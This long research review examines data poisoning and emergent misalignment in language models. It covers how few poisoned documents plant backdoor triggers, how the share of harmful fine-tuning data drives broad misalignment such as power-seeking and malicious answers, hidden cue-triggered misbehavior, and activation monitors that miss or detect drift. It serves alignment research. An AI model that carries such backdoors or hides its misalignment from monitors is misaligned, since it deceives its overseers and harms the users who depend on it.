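Ordinary training text does not connect these triggers to these responses, so the poisoned documents created the connection. The low threshold is therefore not evidence of a latent disposition.

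The models could already produce much of the response that the poisoned documents trained. Pythia's training text included some German. Llama had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but it could already understand them and write fluent answers. Producing gibberish requires even less learning, since a model only has to stop favoring likely tokens. The models still had to learn when to respond in this way. Specifying that rule takes about the same amount of information for a small model as for a large one, which may partly explain why the required number of documents barely changed.

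More complex behaviors may need more documents. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### How rare patterns escape dilution

If clean text almost never contains the trigger, training on it may do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the poisoned behavior. Models also seem to memorize unusual text easily. *How much do language models memorize?*, a 2025 study, found that a small model trained on English memorized the documents with the rarest words most strongly. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token, although the data contained no duplicates.

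Ordinary text behaves differently from poisoned documents. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters, repeating some up to 256 times. The models memorized the same text less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion, so the text's share of the corpus mattered. One possible reason is that a biography shares names, phrases and sentence patterns with millions of other documents, so further training interferes with it more than with a link to a rare trigger.

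*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical account based on a single artificial neuron. If the network's internal features are fixed, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to have the same effect when the poisoned share is cut to a hundredth. If the network can learn new features, it builds a detector for the trigger, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Even then, the required strength would roughly double over the 22-fold range of shares in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, so the theory alone doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough.

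In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning on examples that contradicted it reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where diluting poisoned data with clean examples strengthened its effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples that mentioned a certain name and indirectly encouraged answers in German. The model never answered in German afterward. When the team added 100,000 similar clean examples without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. In datasets with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were.

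Their explanation is that the name and the training task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the German influence to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the name makes the difference. A simple regression model gives

effect = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to learning an association with the task and with the name. With q = 1 and the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

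| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 10 million | 77% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |
| 100 | 10 million | 6% |

Once there are plenty of clean examples, adding more makes almost no difference, and the effect depends only on the number of poisoned ones. This could help explain Souly and colleagues' result, since a pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of text without the trigger. But the formula doesn't include model size, and it can't explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

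Dose-response curves are hard to interpret when the same 5,000 poisoned examples can look harmless or potent depending on what else is in the dataset. A test of the poisoned examples alone would have found no effect.

### Where a constant number fails

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that backdoor success depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the training data. However, none of its 161 fine-tuning runs produced a reliable backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The number needed may be nearly constant within one setting and still differ greatly between settings.

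Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behavior, an unauthorized action by an agent. After pretraining and several rounds of clean further training, 250 documents had no measurable effect in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 documents and one type of trigger, the results were erratic:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Prompts that produced the action |
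|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicts this pattern. But each row comes from a single training run, and results could vary widely between runs that differed only in their seed. In another condition, the rates for three versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. These rates also count a prompt if at least one of its 32 answers included the action.

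Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, with a poisoned share of 0.1%. A second type of trigger succeeded on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The share and number of poisoned documents were both constant, so the larger models were more susceptible to the same dose. This strengthens the suspicion that larger models' greater susceptibility offset some of the dilution of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main series.

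Instruction tuning can remove more of a poisoning effect from larger models than from smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the pretraining data raised the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, a gradual rise with no obvious threshold. The effect was roughly stable across model sizes before instruction tuning. Afterward, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

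For general damage, the poisoned share of the training data also seems to be a more natural measure of dose than the number of poisoned documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. Poisoned and clean data can pull the same predictions in different directions more often on ordinary text than on text containing a rare trigger.

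### Pretraining on text about AI misbehavior

Text about how AI systems behave could shape a disposition more directly than a backdoor does, because it gives the model expectations about its own role. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. One version had ordinary data, and another had most text about AI removed. Two others had about 1% extra synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

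| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Extra text about bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about bad behavior had a small effect that did not carry over to other topics. Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean that the model lost a weak preference for the aligned action, not that it gained an inclination to misbehave. The text about good behavior had a much larger effect, which did carry over. After identical post-training, the model trained on this text still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The model trained on extra text about bad behavior also made fewer, so a higher rate before post-training did not predict a higher rate afterward.

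Timing mattered as well as quantity. A model given 500 million synthetic tokens about good behavior at the very end of training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many tokens throughout training. Tice and colleagues did not vary the amount at a fixed stage, and they trained each version only once, so it is still unknown whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for larger models.

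*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining, using a small artificial world with aligned and misaligned versions of each task. The models saw both versions in pretraining, then learned to give the aligned answers, and finally trained on misaligned answers to a single task. For easy tasks, the pretraining share had little effect on how far the misalignment spread. For a hard task, a larger share raised the ratio of the spread to the change on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. Pretraining had apparently left part of the basis for broad misalignment in place, which the final training brought out.

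## How does misalignment grow with the share of harmful training data?

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code behaved normally. In the original tests, models also behaved normally if the users in their training data had asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause the effect, and the motive it implied seemed to matter.

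### A villain already in the model?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, on text from the model's pretraining. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each one. Among the ten features with the most control over misalignment, the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, normally active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

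Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so a model can reduce its loss on bad advice by strengthening a villain character, which also strengthens that character's other habits. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in a few narrow fields, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a number and carries far less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have taught the model a malicious character from scratch.

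### Replacing good answers with harmful ones

To measure how misalignment grows with the share of harmful training data, researchers replace a known fraction of the good answers in a dataset with harmful ones. They keep the dataset size and training procedure fixed so that every model gets the same amount of fine-tuning, and they use the model trained only on good answers as the baseline. Raising the share of harmful answers also removes good answers that might have counteracted them, so the dose-response curve combines both effects.

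Wang and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in datasets of 6,000. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure, and the effect was mild. They also tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning a misaligned model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment was down to 0.1%. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The same number of steps on correct health advice, a different subject from the original training, brought it down to 0.5%.

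Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in which 10 to 90% of the answers about code, finance, health or law were wrong. They conclude that performance and alignment can get ten times worse once 10 to 25% of the data is wrong, but in their results section they describe the effects of that much wrong data as insignificant. Their graphs, which are better evidence than the conclusion, show moral alignment dropping noticeably only when more than 75% of the data is wrong, and not dropping at all with code. Their baseline is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so a small gap between it and the model trained on 10% wrong data could come from fine-tuning itself.

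### Misalignment that needs a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of good code. They sampled 100 answers from each model to each of eight questions on general subjects, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

Without the coding prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With it, the rates were far higher:

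| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. In GPT-4o, almost all of the rise in misalignment happened below 20%, so a researcher who tested only larger shares would have seen a nearly flat line.

Average misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, and on others it jumped once the share passed a threshold. In one of the questions with a peak, the user offers to grant the model a single wish. To check that pattern, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Choosing the highest and lowest points after seeing the curves exaggerates the difference,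 but noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

A peak would make sense if the harmless conversations helped the model associate misbehavior with code. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar peak when they taught a model to answer in German after a certain name, with the strongest effect when 30% of the examples were poisoned. Nobody has tested this explanation on the wish question.

The cue can be ordinary. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed poisonous recipes for fish with safe recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even when the prompt didn't mention fish or the sea.

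These hidden effects make the quick recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, about 70 times as many good examples as Wang and colleagues had used. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but with the coding prompt it still gave them 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the original model.

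### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

None of these experiments establishes how small a change it could have detected. Kaplan (2026) tried to fix this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions at eleven doses, from 0 to 100% subtly harmful answers. Each dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones, so random differences in which questions had harmful answers couldn't produce a bump in the curve.

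Kaplan's main test used 30 questions unrelated to medicine, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Another model classified the answers, and hedging counted as not aligned. "Drift" is the fall in the percentage of aligned answers compared with the model trained only on correct advice. Every model answered everything twice, so Kaplan could see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. A single pair of samples typically differed by about 3 points. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the full test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points.

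At the lowest doses it detected nothing. Drift was 1.5 points at a dose of 1%, 0.6 at 5% and 0.0 at 7.5%, all within the noise. Those results are with reasoning switched on, which turned out to matter a great deal:

| Harmful share | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
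| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The same trained model shows a threshold between 75% and 90% harmful data when reasoning is on, but its misalignment rises steadily when reasoning is off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 18.6 points at 75% harmful data and 30.6 points at 100%.

Changing the random seed changed these results only a little. Kaplan trained a second Qwen at 75% and 100%. With reasoning on, it drifted by 2.3 points at 75%, compared with 1.2 for the first, and by 12.4 points at 100%, compared with 12.1. A second Llama drifted by 25.3 points at 100%, compared with 30.6 for the first. The other doses had one training run each, so the position of the threshold depends on single runs at 90, 95 and 99%, though these agree with one another. The reasoning-on models also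 ran on different servers, which alone shifted readings by up to about 3 points.

A short burst of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced drift from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to reduce drift, but the effect was smaller and less reliable. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in under 2% of cases, so the model was not disguising bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect.

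He gives a smaller role to the ceiling effect, in which a model with 97% aligned answers has little room to show a change. Judging by log-odds, the ceiling appears to matter more than that. With reasoning off, the 75% dose raised the log-odds of a non-aligned answer by about 1.7. With reasoning on, the baseline model gave non-aligned answers 3.4% of the time, and adding 1.7 to those log-odds gives 15.8%, a drift of about 12 points. The ceiling alone could therefore shrink the drift from 30 points to 12, and reasoning must account for the rest of the fall, to 1 or 2 points.

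Even that remainder may be partly due to the procedure. In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning short after 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, drift at the 75% dose was 4.4 points. The same calculation, using the figures from that experiment, predicts about 6 points. The threshold would probably have looked less sharp if he had tested every dose this way.

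### Why the published thresholds disagree

The share of harmful data at which misalignment becomes visible ranges from 5% to more than 90%:

| Experiment | Model | Harmful data | Share at which misalignment is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, coding prompt | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Health advice | 25% |
| Kaplan, reasoning off | Qwen3.5-9B | Medical advice | 25 to 50% |
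| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Finance, health, law | Above 75% |
| Kaplan, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B | Medical advice | 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, no coding prompt | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Almost none at 90% |

Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both trained GPT-4o on 6,000 health examples but found very different thresholds. The way they collected answers probably explains part of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. A model that would give a harmful answer in one out of five samples at a higher temperature could look perfectly safe at this setting.

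The subject of the training data also matters. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment after training on code than after any kind of bad advice. They attribute this to how they generated the data and to the models' habit of answering in code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar difference in another set of models. Its GPT-4.1 models scored 0.71 for harmfulness after training on wrong trivia answers and 0.39 after insecure code. The percentage of harmful data also doesn't account for differences between individual examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples influence a model far more than others, and that the most influential ones differ between models.

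Some models are also more susceptible than others. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three kinds of bad advice, each mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only Qwen trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. Training length also matters, because models can master a harmful task before they become broadly misaligned (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

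The measured rate of misalignment also depends on what counts as misaligned. Wang and colleagues' grader required malicious intent or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so a model that only expressed a desire for more power would pass, though it would fail Kaplan's classifier. In Kaplan's pilot study, the average score across seven traits fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same rate of misalignment on the usual eight questions can misbehave in quite different ways.

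Small samples also make it hard to compare low rates of misalignment. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Eight questions with 100 answers each yield only 800, and those aren't fully independent because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

### Do internal measurements shift before behavior does?

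Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the data was harmful, for both code and health advice, even though the models' misalignment scores were still zero. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, which perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones when 1% of the examples were harmful. The models produced harmful text only when that share exceeded 7.5%.

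A measured rate of zero may again be a rate too low for the sample to show, so these results don't establish that the output has a threshold while the internal change is gradual. Behavior could be changing from the first harmful example, with the internal measurement detecting the change sooner.

Kaplan's results allow a direct check because he also measured activations in the same models. The method he used, from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), finds a direction in the activations for each of seven traits, then measures how far fine-tuning moves the model along it. The trait closest to self-interest is power-seeking. This table shows how much of the total change between the 0% and 100% doses had occurred at each dose. Behavior was measured with reasoning off.

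| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Behavior, in points | Behavior, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 77% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 87% |

With reasoning off, there is no sign of an internal change that behavior fails to reflect. The internal reading seems to rise faster than behavior at low doses when both are measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the gap almost disappears, and what remains is smaller than the 16% difference between two training seeds. With reasoning on, the same internal changes accompany almost no drift in behavior at doses up to 75%. This looks like a gradual internal change with a threshold in the output, though the threshold depends on the reasoning that comes between the two measurements.

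At the 7.5% dose, most of Kaplan's internal readings had barely moved. The exception was harmlessness, which had shifted by 23% of its full change and completed that change by the 75% dose. Two seeds differed by only 2% on this reading, so the early shift could be real. However, that comparison comes from a single pair of runs, and harmlessness moved the least overall. Wang and colleagues' persona feature may also detect something that a broad trait direction misses. The evidence for a very early internal shift is therefore suggestive and depends on which internal quantity the researcher measures.

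An internal shift also needn't be a shift toward misbehavior. Training on correct medical advice alone moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then added, yet the model became no less aligned. Nghiem and colleagues compared dangerous advice about extreme sports with safe answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the safe answers caused 72% and 65% as much internal movement as the dangerous ones. But across the four models they tested, safe training produced misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% for dangerous training. (When they followed models over the course of training, their monitor raised the alarm before misbehavior in only 4 of 24 runs.)

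Some of this movement reflects only the subject of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares models' activations on the first few words of random web pages before and after fine-tuning. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments", though the pages had nothing to do with finance. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

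Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example is about the same thing, a model can lower its loss by representing that thing constantly. Adding one unrelated text per ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and adding two per example removed most of them. Diluting harmful data with general text could therefore shrink an internal signal just because the dataset has become more varied. The mixtures of Wang and colleagues and of Kaplan avoid this problem because the good and harmful answers cover the same subjects at every dose.

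### Did the training build the trait?

A gradual internal change could occur whether harmful examples strengthen a villainous persona the model already had or build a new one.

The breadth of the effect is the strongest reason to think that something was present before the harmful fine-tuning. Kaplan's medical answers did not teach Qwen to ask for more computing power or autonomy, so the connection between bad medical advice and self-interest must have come mostly from earlier training. The toxic persona feature also worked in GPT-4o before any harmful fine-tuning, although a model can be able to portray a villain without being inclined to behave like one.

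Kaplan favors the view that harmful fine-tuning mostly erodes a model's existing alignment, exposing a bad tendency that safety training had hidden, instead of teaching the model something new. Wang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this view. They repeated their experiments on a GPT-4o that had never had safety training. If safety training were all that hid the bad tendency, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. But before harmful fine-tuning it scored 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After harmful fine-tuning, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o given the same training. Learning to be a helpful assistant might also hide bad tendencies, though, so the result doesn't rule out Kaplan's view altogether.

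Conditional misalignment is the clearest sign that fine-tuning added something new to the model. GPT-4o presumably had no prior tendency to turn malicious when fishing trips came up, and the recipes created that link. The malicious persona may already have been in the model, but the model learned when to adopt it from fine-tuning.

The lack of drift at low doses is weaker evidence for installation than it might seem. Kaplan's 7.5% dose contained 450 harmful answers, as many bad examples as Kane and colleagues used to expose hidden behaviors. But Kaplan's model also trained on 5,550 correct answers and reasoned before it responded, so a latent tendency might not have shown.

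A better test would apply the same series of doses to two models that differ only in how much misbehavior appeared in their pretraining data. The artificial-world experiments that varied the share of misaligned pretraining data came close to this. If the model pretrained on more misbehavior became misaligned at a lower dose, the difference would have to come from something present before the harmful fine-tuning.

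## Does longer fine-tuning reveal a disposition or create one?

Researchers can also keep the harmful data fixed and test a model at intervals as it trains. If misbehavior appears only near the end, the extra training may have created it, or it may have been growing since the first step at a level too low to detect.

### What a training step measures

In each training step, a model processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the target answers more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Forty steps cover 5,120 examples in batches of 128 but 320 in batches of 8. Once the model has seen the whole dataset, further steps repeat the same examples.

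How quickly a model changes also depends on the training method. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. Internal drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within 10 when they trained all the parameters. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on written answers caused misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement learning did.

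Training steps also differ from steering strength because each step changes the model that the next step trains. The order of training can therefore matter as well as the amount. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tests this with direct preference optimization, where a setting called β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. It compares 200 steps at β = 0.01 with 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second schedule gave worse logic scores (−0.12 against 0.29) despite ending at the same β. It was also twice as long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting at a higher β from the effect of the extra steps.

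Training loss may be a better measure of dose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in most runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset barely altered this relationship. But loss is partly a response to training, and in some runs it fell quickly and then leveled off, after which it could no longer distinguish longer runs from shorter ones.

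### Forty steps of insecure code

The largest study of training duration is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained each open model for one pass through the data, about 40 steps, and repeated nearly every run with a second random seed. Every four or five steps, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

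To measure misalignment, they had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, they counted a model as misaligned only if it scored lower than a copy trained on secure code by a statistically significant margin.

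GPT-4o became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so with both seeds, and 3 more with one seed. For these seven open-model runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last "safe" checkpoint, where the gap was not yet significant, and measured how much of the insecure coding habit the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step, by seed | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
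| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task, and that stopping early can usually prevent it.

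Larger models showed larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. The correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each model, so 40 steps were not the same dose for every model.

### What a safe checkpoint can miss

A checkpoint without a significant gap may still be partly misaligned. At the end of training, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 2.29 points with a p-value of 0.010. If its earlier results were equally noisy, a gap of about 1.7 points, or three-quarters of the final effect, would have counted as safe. The ordinary DeepSeek-V3.1 provides better evidence for a late onset, because its gap stayed close to zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

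A real delay can occur without a separate late stage of training. Suppose each step adds 0.25 to the log-odds of both writing insecure code and giving a misaligned answer, but the log-odds start at −2 for insecure code and −9 for a misaligned answer. Insecure code then reaches a probability of 50% after 8 steps, and a misaligned answer does so after 36.

| Step | Insecure code | Misaligned answers | Log-odds of a misaligned answer |
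|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.01% | −9 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.09% | −7 |
| 16 | 88% | 0.7% | −5 |
| 24 | 98% | 4.7% | −3 |
| 32 | 99.8% | 27% | −1 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 73% | 1 |

At step 16 the model has nearly learned the task, but its misaligned answers lower the average alignment score by less than 0.1 points, too little to detect with 720 completions. Both tendencies grew at the same rate from the start, and the model appears to learn the task first and become misaligned later only because they started at different levels.

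The GPT-4o results also suggest that misalignment can begin at low doses. OpenAI doesn't give outside users intermediate training checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the dose by reducing the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They emphasize this 76.5% reduction, but the remaining gap was still highly significant.

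They also tested whether early stopping had prevented misalignment or only hidden it, by giving the models system prompts that told them to be evil or malicious. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% for the copy trained on secure code than to the 74% for the fully trained model. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time on the adversarial prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53% and well above the secure copy's 21 to 27%. So Qwen had acquired much of the tendency before it appeared on ordinary prompts. Dose may partly explain the difference between the two models, since DeepSeek's last safe checkpoint came at step 8 and Qwen's at step 12 or 24.

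The delay also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after only 39% of the total fall in training loss. No model still passed as safe after 90% of that fall. Many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which makes them closer to medical advice than to code, so learning the task itself may have lowered the scores.

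### Did good behavior erode?

Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning could mean that fine-tuning gradually wore away good behavior from earlier training, or that it built up a new bad trait. Schreiber and Goldstein favor the first explanation, partly because models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during insecure-code training (a correlation of −0.60).

This correlation is weak evidence for erosion. If fine-tuning brought every model to a similar final score, the models with the highest starting scores would fall furthest, whatever the cause. Starting alignment also did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure copies (−0.15), which the study defines as emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

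Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument for erosion in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat training as data compression and derive that further fine-tuning disturbs a model's fit to a small dataset much more than its fit to a large one. Alignment data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so further fine-tuning should tend to move the model back toward its pretrained behavior. In their experiments, aligned behavior declined quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained state.

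If harmful fine-tuning only undid alignment training, the resulting model should resemble the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question. All seven misaligned models had harmlessness scores significantly different from the pretrained model's on 320 questions about harmful subjects, as did three of five models on 1,414 everyday questions. The average correlation between the misaligned and pretrained models' scores was about 0.3. The misaligned models therefore kept some of the pretrained model's pattern, but most of the variation between questions had other sources.

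They also found that a model's activations on a question before harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward. This could reflect tendencies the model already had. But activations also encode a question's subject, and some subjects probably offer more opportunities for harmful answers.

### The search for a sudden transition

An abrupt internal change when misbehavior appears would be evidence against steady drift. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported one in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, named for models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. They fine-tuned a model using an adapter, a small trainable addition so simple that a few vectors described everything it changed. During training, those vectors suddenly changed direction near the point where the model became misaligned.

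Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this kind of test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity between the displacements from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The similarity is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has reversed direction. It spiked around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later rounds of training, the similarity rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The result shows that the signal is unreliable, but they tested only one model and one main dataset, so it does not show that sudden transitions never happen.

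A large change during fine-tuning may also have little to do with alignment. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Arnold and Lörch divided the change in a model's answers into several aspects. As Schreiber and Goldstein summarize the results, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and declined last, about 97% of the way through training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in the model's internals during such a run could easily reflect the new style.

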